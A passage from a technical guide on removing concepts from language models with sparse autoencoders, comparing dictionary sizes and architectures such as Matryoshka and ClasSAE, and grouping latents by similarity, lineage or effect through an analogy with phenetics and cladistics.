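4. **Ablate each suspect twice.** First zero the whole latent, then subtract only what remains after projecting out $p$. If the first ablation changes the model's answer and the second doesn't, the latent has probably absorbed the concept. A high share without an effect on the answer is weaker evidence, because the model may not use what the probe detects.

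5. **See where else the suspects fire.** A latent like "st anywhere" needs a repair that applies only when the concept is present. The probe can serve as the condition, although its mistakes then become the edit's mistakes.

6. **Look for hedging.** Train probes for the close neighbours and zero the chosen latent. If a neighbour's score moves, and especially if it falls below its usual level on inputs where the neighbour is absent, the latent probably contains part of that neighbour. A larger dictionary may offer a cleaner latent, but it will need the same checks for absorption.

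If one or two latents account for most of the misses, projecting the concept out of them is a reasonable repair. If the misses are spread over dozens of latents, the editor should probably try another dictionary, because repairing them all is difficult and each repair can cause its own damage.

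## Choosing a dictionary size and architecture

If one dictionary doesn't work, an editor can usually try others. The public Gemma Scope collection includes dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents for some layers. Studies seem to disagree about which size to use. One found that larger dictionaries made edits more selective in larger models, while another found that they usually made concepts harder to isolate.

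### Forgetting fictional authors

Hatua and colleagues obtained the result in favour of large dictionaries using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large (117, 345 and 774 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B on it. Because the authors are invented, the models could only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. For the layers of each model, they trained ReLU SAEs in five sizes, from about 4,000 to about 64,000 latents.

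The edit is the partial suppression described earlier, applied to the 50 to 500 latents with the highest contrast (average activation on text about the author to forget, minus the average on text about the others). If $\tilde{c}_i$ is a latent's contrast, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among those selected, the edit multiplies its activation by

$$w_i = e^{-4\tilde{c}_i}$$

They score the result by its selectivity:

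$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{forget}} + \epsilon}{\Delta_{\text{retain}} + \epsilon}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the increase in the model's loss on that set of examples, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An edit that raises the loss by 0.6 on the forget set and 0.2 on the retain set has a selectivity of 3. The averages over all layers were:

| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
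|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped a lot in the two larger models, somewhat in GPT-2 Medium, and not at all in GPT-2 Small. The larger models' longer activation vectors don't explain this difference, since with 32 latents per vector entry, selectivity was 6.06 in Llama and 2.92 in GPT-2 Medium. The choice of layer mattered too, but no layer was consistently best across models.

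#### What the ratio hides

A ratio can be high because an edit causes a lot of forgetting or because it barely changes anything, so Hatua and colleagues also report the two changes separately, calculated from median perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

| Model | Forget and retain changes, 4K | Forget and retain changes, 64K |
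|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94.3 and 42.1 | 18.3 and 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17.5 and 7.0 | 3.4 and 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 20.6 and 12.7 | 108.7 and 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.2 and 3.0 | 132.7 and 23.8 |

In the two smaller models, the same procedure had a much weaker effect with the largest dictionary. GPT-2 Medium's gain also disappeared, since its ratio was 2.5 at 4K and 2.4 at 64K. In Llama, the edit became much stronger, but the damage to retained knowledge increased eightfold. GPT-2 Large is the best evidence for a large dictionary, because forgetting increased fivefold while the damage less than doubled.

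Perplexity may also exaggerate the gain in Llama. The formula for selectivity uses loss, but the published ratios may have been computed from perplexity, because ratios computed that way are close to them (5.6, against a published 6.06, for the largest Llama dictionary). Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, which inflates the ratio for strong edits. If both sets started at a perplexity of 10, the Llama figures would correspond to a loss ratio of 2.3 at 4K and 2.2 at 64K, which is no gain. For GPT-2 Large the ratio would still rise, from 1.4 to 2.1. The starting value of 10 is a guess, but the calculation shows why an editor should compare dictionaries at similar edit strengths.

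The dictionaries probably also differed in sparsity. The training penalty applied to the average activation over all latents, so adding latents reduced the penalty per unit of activation. With Llama's fixed coefficient, this penalty was a sixteenth as large in the largest dictionary as in the smallest. For the GPT-2 models, Hatua and colleagues also lowered the coefficient as the dictionary grew, so the ratio was 1/256. L0 may well have risen with dictionary size as a result, but they don't report L0.

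The SAEs were trained only on text about the retained authors, so they may reconstruct text about the forgotten authors less accurately. Since the edit doesn't add the reconstruction error back, this alone could raise the loss more on the forget set. Running each SAE without suppressing any latents would show how much of the selectivity comes from reconstruction error, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

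#### Do larger dictionaries separate the authors better?

Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries help when different latents fire on the forget and retain sets. They measure this with the Jaccard overlap, the number of latents active on both sets divided by the number active on either. A value of 1 means the same latents fire on both.

Among the 2,048 latents with the highest contrast, the overlap fell from 0.90 to 0.47 in GPT-2 Large as the dictionary grew, and rose from 0.89 to nearly 1 in GPT-2 Small. Both changes fit the explanation. But the overlap also halved in GPT-2 Medium, where selectivity improved much less. In Llama, the overlap rose from 0.91 to 0.95 as the dictionary grew from 4K to 16K, while selectivity rose from 3.08 to 4.35.

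The comparison is somewhat uneven, because 2,048 latents are half of the smallest dictionary but 3% of the largest. Counting every latent in use avoids this problem, but the overlap in Llama then drops from 0.84 to 0.34 between 8K and 16K and hardly changes at larger sizes, while selectivity keeps rising. Separation between the two sets therefore explains at most part of the rise in selectivity.

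### The case for smaller dictionaries

The evidence against large dictionaries comes mainly from SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven architectures on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. One of their tests was spurious correlation removal (SCR), which measures whether ablating a few latents removes an unwanted signal from a biased classifier. On Gemma, they found:

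| Measure | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Generally better in every architecture |
| How well a language model can describe single latents | Generally better in every architecture |
| Absorption | Worse in every architecture, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs |
| SCR | Worse in most architectures, better in Matryoshka SAEs |

They think feature splitting is the likely cause. If a large dictionary divides "female" among many latents, ablating 20 of them leaves part of the signal. Absorption and SCR also got worse with size in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have up to a million latents.

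Two details weaken the case. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the larger ones may have needed more training. The SCR result, unlike the absorption result, also depends on a measure that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) recommends avoiding because the measure fails several basic checks.

### Can both results be right?

Model size alone can't explain why the two results differ. Gemma-2-2B is larger than any of the models that forgot fictional authors, yet most architectures did worse on it as the dictionary grew. The number of latents ablated doesn't fully explain the difference either. Karvonen and colleagues mainly ablated 20 latents, compared with 50 to 500 in the fictional-author study, but when they varied the number from 5 to 500, most architectures still did worse with larger dictionaries.

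The SAE architecture explains some of the disagreement. The study used ReLU SAEs, which were an exception in SAEBench because their SCR scores improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also had the lowest SCR scores of any architecture, so they had more room to improve.

How the edit turns latents down may matter more than dictionary size, but a larger dictionary can separate concepts better. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2025) compared two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and fairly similar L0s (116 and 93). It scored how clearly a latent's activations differ between concepts, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). On a dataset with 14 topics, the model's own neurons scored 0.41, the smaller SAE 0.62 and the larger one 0.68. The larger SAE also scored higher on the other four datasets.

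They then removed concepts with a method that estimates, for each activation, the probability $\pi$ that it came from the target concept, and multiplies the activation by $1 - \pi$. For example, suppose the target is sports and the only other topic is business. If an activation of 3 is three times as common on sports text as on business text, $\pi$ is 0.75 and the edit keeps a quarter of the activation. With this method, the larger SAE consistently did better, and SAEs did better than the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the edit set the chosen units to zero instead, SAEs did better in only 19 of 40. A partial edit can use the finer distinctions in a large dictionary. The author study also suppressed latents partially, whereas SCR uses zero ablation.

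The two tests also differed in how broad their targets were. SCR removes broad signals such as gender or whether a review is positive, and splitting makes these harder to collect. One author's biography is much narrower, so a small dictionary may have no latents specific enough for it. This explanation is plausible, but neither study varied only the breadth of the target. It is also weakened because the SAEs in the author study weren't trained on text about the forgotten authors, so they couldn't have learned latents for them from such text. Finer latents for subjects such as birthplaces or genres might still have helped.

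These results suggest starting with a large dictionary when the target is narrow and will be partially suppressed, and with a smaller one when the target is broad and will be zero-ablated. Many edits fall between these cases, such as removing a broad concept while keeping a few specific instances of it. These edits require broad and narrow latents in the same dictionary.

### How Matryoshka SAEs keep broad latents

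A Matryoshka SAE is a set of nested dictionaries. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train one for Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents. It contains four smaller dictionaries, called prefixes, made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. Each prefix must reconstruct the activation vector using only its own latents.

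The loss for one input $x$ takes four steps to compute:

1. The encoder computes all the activations once. A rule called BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so that an average of $K$ latents fire per input, and sets the rest to zero.
2. The decoder reconstructs $x$ from the first 2,048 latents alone, and the squared error is recorded.
3. The decoder adds the contributions of the next group of latents and computes the error again. It repeats this until all 65,536 latents are included.
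4. The loss is the sum of the five errors.

In symbols, leaving out a small extra term that helps to keep latents in use, this is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

where $M$ is the set of five sizes. A latent in the first group affects all five errors, while one in the last group affects only the final error. The early positions therefore favour latents that are useful on many inputs, and narrower latents can go later.

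The toy model of absorption shows why this protects a broad latent. The parent feature $p$ occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with its child $c$ on 5%. Suppose the first prefix contains only the parent's latent and the full dictionary contains both. The average squared errors are:

| Dictionary | First latent alone | Both latents |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's latent fires whenever the parent is present | 0.05 | 0 |
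| The child's latent absorbs the parent | 0.10 | 0 |

The reconstruction loss of an ordinary SAE includes only the error in the right-hand column. That error is zero for both dictionaries, so the pressure for sparsity favours absorption. The loss of a Matryoshka SAE also includes the error of the first latent alone, which doubles under absorption. Absorption can still occur if the pressure for sparsity outweighs this increase.

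Bussmann and colleagues saw this effect in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and another for female names that still fired on both. Zeroing the female-names latent would remove what the names have in common, including from "Lily", but leave what is specific to "Lily" in its own latent. An editor who also wants to remove the name "Lily" can zero both latents.

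On Gemma-2-2B, they compared the Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same size, both with an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly less accurately, and the extra 2% of variance they leave unexplained goes into the error term, which an ablation can't affect. They also took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues increased the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost every measure, while other architectures often got worse.

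#### The price of a small inner dictionary

The smallest prefix is a small dictionary, so it is prone to hedging, and the Matryoshka loss encourages this by counting that prefix's error separately. Chanin and colleagues, who described hedging, therefore give each prefix's error its own weight. A weight of zero on every inner prefix produces an ordinary SAE, which suffers from absorption, while a very large weight produces hedging. In their toy example, a weight of 0.25 balanced absorption and hedging almost perfectly. That value depends on the toy data, so another model would need its own.

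*HiPACE* similarly shows, in its mathematical analysis of absorption, that the first latent points along the parent's direction only under an extra assumption about the data or the training, because the average activation also contains parts of all the children. An editor should therefore check a broad Matryoshka latent for hedging before zeroing it.

Tests with known features support the Matryoshka architecture but also show its limits. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 features, many of them arranged as parents and children, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. The latents of Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, despite poor reconstruction. Their average F1 for detecting a feature peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels reached 0.97. The Matryoshka SAEs also did worse at low L0, apparently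 because many of their latents stopped firing.

Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee repeatable latents either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the same useful latents may not appear in another training run or at another level of sparsity. Anyone who retrains the dictionary has to select the latents again.

### When a Matryoshka SAE edits badly

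One unlearning test shows that a Matryoshka SAE can be a poor choice. In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on photograph embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, and most had an L0 of about 380. They then trained a classifier on the reconstructed embeddings and tried to make it forget one class of image at a time by suppressing each latent in proportion to the strength of its association with that class.

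As a control, they shuffled the strengths of association among the same latents and repeated the edit. This shows whether it matters how strongly the edit suppresses each latent, or only which latents it selects:

| SAE | Extra loss of accuracy on the forgotten class, compared with the shuffled edit | Loss of accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.000 | 0.421 |
| BatchTopK | −0.284 | 0.075 |
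| Standard ReLU | 0.224 | 0.055 |
| ClasSAE Hard | 0.816 | 0.011 |

The zero for the Matryoshka SAE means that the real and shuffled edits reduced accuracy on the target class equally, perhaps because both destroyed it. It doesn't show that the classifier could still recognize the class. The loss of 42 percentage points on the other classes is clearly bad. The edit also changed this SAE's latents more than any other SAE's, which probably explains much of the damage.

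The same SAE did well on smaller edits. In a test that ablates 20 latents for one class and compares the damage to that class with the damage to others, it scored 0.431, close to the best score of 0.453. With 600 latents, it scored 0.015. Broad latents serve many classes, so suppressing many of them is likely to harm other classes. Only 38% of this SAE's latents ever fired, and its L0 was far above the usual range, so the result may not apply to a well-trained Matryoshka SAE for a language model.

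#### Training the dictionary with labels

The ClasSAE method uses the fact that an editor already knows which concept to remove. It trains an SAE together with a table that records which classes each latent serves. The total number of assignments in the table is fixed at an average of 40 classes per latent, so it can't assign every latent to every class. An extra loss term rewards the SAE when the latents that fire on an image are assigned to the image's class. If 40 latents fire on a picture of a cat and the table assigns 30 of them to cats, the score for "cat" is 0.75.

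The loss changes both the table and the encoder, so the latents become more specific to the classes. When Stępień and colleagues shuffled the class labels during training, the forgetting score fell from 0.816 to 0.016, which suggests that the improvement came from the labels. (Their main version, which differs slightly from the "Hard" one in the table, also scored 0.816.) ClasSAE Hard had worse reconstruction than BatchTopK, explaining 91% of the variance compared with 97%, and took about an hour to train instead of less than ten minutes.

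ClasSAE versions also need more latents for each class. With 20 latents ablated, ClasSAE Hard scored 0.064, well below the Matryoshka SAE, but with 600 it scored 0.517. So the best architecture depends on how many latents the editor is willing to change.

For a language model, the specification's labelled examples could provide the classes, although this study didn't test that. The editor would need enough labelled text to train the dictionary, and would have to retrain it if the concept's boundary changed. Labels could also make the latents match a human category that the model doesn't use, so the editor would still need to test the edited model's behaviour.

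### Can description length choose the size?

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a way to choose a dictionary without labels. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activation vectors to someone who already has the decoder, and prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits at a given accuracy. For each active latent, the sender has to transmit its activation and its position in the dictionary. With $D$ latents and $B$ bits of precision per activation, the description length is at most about

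$$\text{DL} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A larger dictionary usually lowers L0, but identifying each active latent then takes more bits. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation, describing each token takes 1,405 bits. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, so it saves bits only if L0 falls by about three or more.

Sending GPT-2's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the formula's bracket instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs.

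They tried the rule on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs that differed in size but had the same reconstruction error. The narrowest had latents for small fragments of digits, and the widest had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for strokes that several digits share, which seems a sensible level of detail.

The rule can also discourage some unnecessary splits. Suppose two features each occur on 10% of inputs, independently, and an SAE can add a third latent for inputs with both. Adding it always lowers L0, but if the code records only which latents are on, the description grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If the features instead occur together on 8% of inputs, the third latent shortens the description from 0.938 to 0.685 bits, so it is worth adding.

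Yet the rule fails on two examples that matter for edits. In the "blue square" example, an SAE with six latents for colours and shapes needs about 19 bits per object at 7-bit precision, while one with nine composites needs about 10. The composites are therefore better under the rule, but they make it impossible to remove "blue" without also removing the shape. In the toy model of absorption, recording which latents are on takes 1.10 bits without absorption and 1.01 with it, so absorption is also better under the rule. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a code that includes the child only when the parent is present. That would take 0.99 bits without absorption, but an ordinary SAE doesn't have that structure.

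Later work offers little support for using description length to plan edits. Karvonen and colleagues explored it for SAEBench but didn't include it among their eight measures. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) found that a method designed to use fewer dictionary entries also reconstructed images more accurately. This fits the theory but doesn't involve removing a concept. Description length may help exclude extreme dictionary sizes, but an editor can't rely on it to choose between two reasonable ones.

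### Trying several sizes

Other general scores are also poor substitutes for trying the edit. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of SAEs for medical images, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the model's activations and chose the middle size because the largest had many latents that never fired. But a dictionary with many unused latents can still steer well. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), the best of 15 dictionaries for steering used only 10.5% of its latents and reconstructed worse than average. Steering scores at one combination of size and sparsity ranged from 45.5% to 63.9%, and differences between dictionary sizes can easily be smaller than that range.

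A practical comparison could go as follows:

1. Choose three sizes about four times apart, such as 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, for the same layer. Add a Matryoshka SAE if one is available. Keep L0 similar across them, ideally between 50 and 150, the range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend as a compromise. If training new SAEs, train at least two of each size with different random seeds.

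2. Run each SAE without changing any latents and add its reconstruction error back. The model's output should be the same as before. If it isn't, the comparison will include damage that has nothing to do with the edit.

3. Select latents separately in each dictionary, using the same examples and the same method. Latent numbers don't carry over between dictionaries.

4. Try several strengths of edit, or several numbers of latents if the edit uses zero ablation. Record the forget and retain changes separately for each one.

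5. Set a limit on the damage to retained knowledge and compare how much each dictionary forgets at that limit. This avoids rewarding a dictionary just because the same settings happened to produce a stronger or weaker edit.

6. Choose on one set of examples and confirm the choice on another. The best of many attempts will usually look better than it is.

Suppose the company removing the novelist's biography allows the loss on retained questions to rise by 0.05. At that limit, the dictionary with 16,000 latents raises the loss on her biography by 0.9, and the one with 65,000 raises it by 1.2. But the larger dictionary raises the loss on questions about her health by only 0.1, compared with 0.7 for the smaller one. The specification covers her health, so the company should use the smaller dictionary or search the larger one for the latents it missed.

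## Grouping latents by resemblance, by lineage or by effect

Several latents will probably fire on text about the novelist, whichever dictionary the company chooses. One may respond to her family, another to her health and a third to the plots of her books. The editor has to decide which of these latents count as one concept before switching any off.

Biologists have argued over whether to group organisms by resemblance, as pheneticists do, or by descent, as cladists do. Someone editing a model can group latents in similar ways, or by their effect on the model's output.

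### How pheneticists and cladists classify

Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath set out phenetics in 1963 as a procedure that other biologists could repeat:

1. List many observable traits and record which ones each organism has.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair, for example as the share of traits on which they match. Every trait counts equally.
3. Join the most similar pair, then the next most similar, until a tree connects all the organisms. Cutting the tree at a chosen level of similarity gives the groups.

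The entomologist Willi Hennig developed cladistics to group organisms by their most recent common ancestor. As the University of Maryland explains in its course notes, Hennig expected direct ancestors to be hard to find, and even harder to tell apart from their close relatives. The method therefore infers common ancestry from derived traits, which are traits that changed at some point in a group's evolution:

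1. Compare the organisms with an outgroup, a relative that branched off earlier, to work out which form of each trait is the ancestral one.
2. Set aside ancestral traits, and any derived trait that only one of the organisms has.
3. Group the organisms that share derived traits. If the traits conflict, choose the tree that requires the fewest separate changes.

The two procedures can give different groups from the same data. In this table, the heart and the calls come from notes by Memorial University, and a salamander serves as the outgroup. (The last row is simplified, since geckos also call.)

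| Trait | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird | Salamander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four walking legs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Teeth | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Body heat mostly from its surroundings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Feathers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Four-chambered heart | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vocal calls | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The lizard and the crocodile match on four of the six traits, the crocodile and the bird on two, and the lizard and the bird on none. A pheneticist would therefore group the crocodile with the lizard.

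A cladist would ignore the first three traits, which are probably ancestral because the salamander has them too. Feathers are derived, but only the bird has them, so they can't group it with another animal. That leaves the heart and the calls, which put the crocodile with the bird.

### What each school said against the other

Cladists objected that overall resemblance mixes two kinds of similarity. Human arms and whale flippers are alike because both come from the forelimb of a common ancestor. Birds and mammals both have four-chambered hearts, but these evolved separately. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Phenetic Taxonomy (B)*, phenetics gives both kinds equal weight. Pheneticists replied that a few misleading traits would do little harm among many.

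Another objection was that the result depends on which traits someone lists. Dropping the first three rows of the table would make the crocodile more similar to the bird than to the lizard. Memorial University's *Concepts of Phenetic & Patristic distance, and Cladistic relationship* gives the example of lizard limbs, which differ more from crocodile limbs than from the remnants found in snakes. Pheneticists answered by using more traits and by publishing every step, which lets others repeat the calculation. Someone still has to choose the traits, however.

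Pheneticists objected that descent was unknowable and that a classification should rest on what people can observe. Cladists replied that a family tree is a hypothesis, which newly examined traits can contradict, and that testing it doesn't require finding the ancestors. Pheneticists also objected that cladistics ignores how much an organism has changed. Cladists group birds with crocodiles, for example, even though flight has made birds look very different. They answered that the amount of change is a separate question from who is related to whom.

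According to the University of Maryland's *Phylogenetic Systematics*, grouping organisms by ancestry (cladistics) had eclipsed grouping them by overall similarity (phenetics) by the mid-1970s. Cladistics prevailed because most taxonomists wanted to know about evolutionary relationships. A zookeeper deciding which enclosures need heating should still group crocodiles with lizards, because both depend on external heat, even though crocodiles are more closely related to birds.

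### Grouping latents that resemble each other

Latents can resemble each other in the directions they add or in the inputs on which they fire. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, write the two measures as

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k \qquad\qquad s_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

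where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. Decoder similarity, $s_{\text{dec}}$, is the cosine between the two directions. Activation similarity, $s_{\text{act}}$, is 1 if the latents always fire together in the same proportion, and 0 if they never fire together.

Clustering then groups latents the way phenetics groups organisms. The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of traits, because Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can score 1 for similarity of direction and 0 for firing together, or the reverse, even in an SAE that reconstructs its inputs perfectly. If one latent adds the "blue" direction for squares and another adds it for circles, their directions are identical but they never fire together. If a country and its currency always appear together in some set of texts, their latents could fire together every time and still add directions at right angles.

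The measures mostly agreed for the closely aligned GPT-2 latents that Leask and colleagues compared, but the two latents in each pair came from different dictionaries. An editor usually compares latents within one dictionary, where sparsity pressure makes two latents with nearly the same direction less likely to fire on the same input.

Grouping latents by activation similarity can miss cases where one latent splits into several. Suppose a broad latent in a small dictionary splits into narrower ones that divide its inputs between them. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the activation similarity between the broad latent and each narrower one is $\sqrt{m_i/m}$, where $m_i/m$ is the narrower latent's share of the broad latent's average squared activation. If four narrower latents have equal shares, each has a similarity of 0.5 with the broad latent and 0 with the other three. A threshold of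 0.7 would find a split into two equal parts but miss one into three equal parts.

A high threshold on decoder similarity also finds few near-duplicates. In some SAEs, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found only 10 to 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. Those still in use were atypical. Near-duplicates were much more common in SAEs for Inception-v1, an image model. Someone editing a language model will probably need a lower threshold, which will also include latents for neighbouring concepts.

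The right threshold also depends on how the dictionary was trained. In the toy experiments of *Sparse but Wrong*, the average cosine between latents was lowest when L0 matched the true number of active features, because latents mixed in parts of the same features when L0 was too high or too low. Two latents may therefore look alike because the dictionary has the wrong L0, regardless of what the model represents.

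### Following a latent through larger dictionaries

An editor can group latents by lineage using smaller dictionaries. If one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to five in a large one, those five form a family. Stitching finds such families between two dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, followed latents through nine dictionaries, from 512 to 131,072 latents. They trained the dictionaries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

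About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. Latents that fired often were the most likely to persist. This overlap is compatible with the many new latents that Leask and colleagues found, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still have room for new ones.

Peng and colleagues also traced what happened to a latent for the prefix "a" in one model. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of inputs on which the main "a" latent fired.

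| Prefix | 512 latents | 2,048 latents |
|---|---|---|
| "ah" | 100% | 100% |
| "ab" | 96% | 24% |
| "ap" | 88% | 34% |
| "as" | 99% | 39% |

In the larger of these dictionaries, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent. Peng and colleagues expressed the direction of each of these latents as a combination of directions from the largest dictionary, which they used as a stand-in for the true features. The "ab" latent was 0.85 times an "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction, and the "ap" latent was 0.84 times "ap" plus 0.34 times "a".

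These siblings hardly resemble each other. If the underlying directions are at right angles, the cosine between the "ab" and "ap" latents is only about $0.36 \times 0.34 = 0.12$. Clustering by direction at any usual threshold would separate them, although each carries part of "a". Grouping by lineage keeps them together because they all took over inputs from the same broad latent.

#### Do lost parents come back?

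As the dictionaries grew further, a latent for "a" as a whole returned. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts this. They argue that larger dictionaries recover more of a fixed set of features, starting with the most common, and that a large enough dictionary has separate latents for parents and children. In the largest dictionary for one model, they found 114,762 parent-child pairs, including a chain from "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns / rosti".

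Dorrell's theory rules out such pairs in an optimal dictionary, but it assumes a different training objective. Dorrell's objective penalizes the total strength of activations, so merging a parent into its child reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit how many latents fire but don't penalize their strength. When they raised that limit in the smaller dictionaries to match the largest ones, the "a" latent no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes.

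An editor whose broad latent has disappeared could therefore try a dictionary with a higher L0. But the evidence comes from embeddings of whole texts, and a language model's activations at single tokens may behave differently.

Even a correct family doesn't determine what an ablation removes. Let $p$ be the parent's direction and $c$ the child's, both present at strength 1. Peng and colleagues point out that a dictionary can rebuild the same vector in many ways without changing which latents fire:

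$$p + c = (1 + \lambda)\,p + (c - \lambda p)$$

The two dictionaries have the same family tree, but zeroing the parent's latent has a different effect in each. With $\lambda = 0$, it leaves $c$, as the editor would want. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the parent's latent adds $1.5p$, so zeroing it leaves $c - 0.5p$.

### Finding parents within one dictionary

A single Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries of several sizes, so an editor can look for a narrow latent's parent among the earlier, broader latents. The usual test is whether the parent fires on nearly all the inputs where the child does. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show that this test finds many false parents.

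One latent in an SAE for GPT-2 Small fired mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Three other latents passed the test as its children. Two covered special cases of time, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time latent was also weakly active. Another latent, which had no clear meaning, fired on 20% of all tokens and passed as the parent of most of the latents that fired less often. Sharing a parent that fires so widely is little evidence that latents belong together.

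Cao and colleagues add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child fires, and take the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the child's concept. The pair's score is the smaller of two overlaps:

$$S = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

Here $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and parent. A high score means that both latents contribute to the child's concept. The political latent scored poorly because the time latent's direction contributed little to it. An edit that zeroed the parent would therefore remove little of the child's concept.

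Their Tree SAE builds the family into the dictionary by assigning a parent to each latent below the top level. A latent can fire only when its parent does, and each level must improve on the reconstruction of the levels above it. In tests with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had far more pairs that met both conditions than Matryoshka SAEs, and similar rates of splitting and absorption. They also had more latents that never fired, and some of their assigned pairs still failed the second condition. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether ablating a whole branch removes a concept cleanly.

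### Following features through a model's training

The training of the language model itself is the closest thing to real descent, because each checkpoint develops from the one before. Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint doesn't reveal this history, since each dictionary numbers its latents differently. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models' output weights develop, describes matching the latents afterwards as error-prone and instead fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints.

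Such a dictionary is called a crosscoder. For a checkpoint $t$, it rebuilds the activation vector as

$$\hat{x}^{(t)} = \sum_i f_i\,d_i^{(t)} + b^{(t)}$$

The activation $f_i$ is the same for every checkpoint, but the direction $d_i^{(t)}$ can change. If a feature doesn't exist yet at some checkpoint, the sparsity penalty pushes the length of its direction there towards zero, so the lengths show when the feature appears and fades.

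*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed at random initialisation and gradually decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Simple features tended to form earlier. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that help the model continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

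Around step 1,000, most features also turned almost at right angles to their previous directions. Matching latents by decoder cosine would have failed to track them through this change. After that, their directions changed slowly.

In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut tracked features by their effect instead of their length. They estimated how much zeroing each feature would harm a model's grammar at three checkpoints, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. In Pythia-1B, a feature that detects the word piece "-ans" had 53% of its effect at the earliest checkpoint and 15% at the last. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had 2% at the earliest checkpoint and 68% at the middle one.

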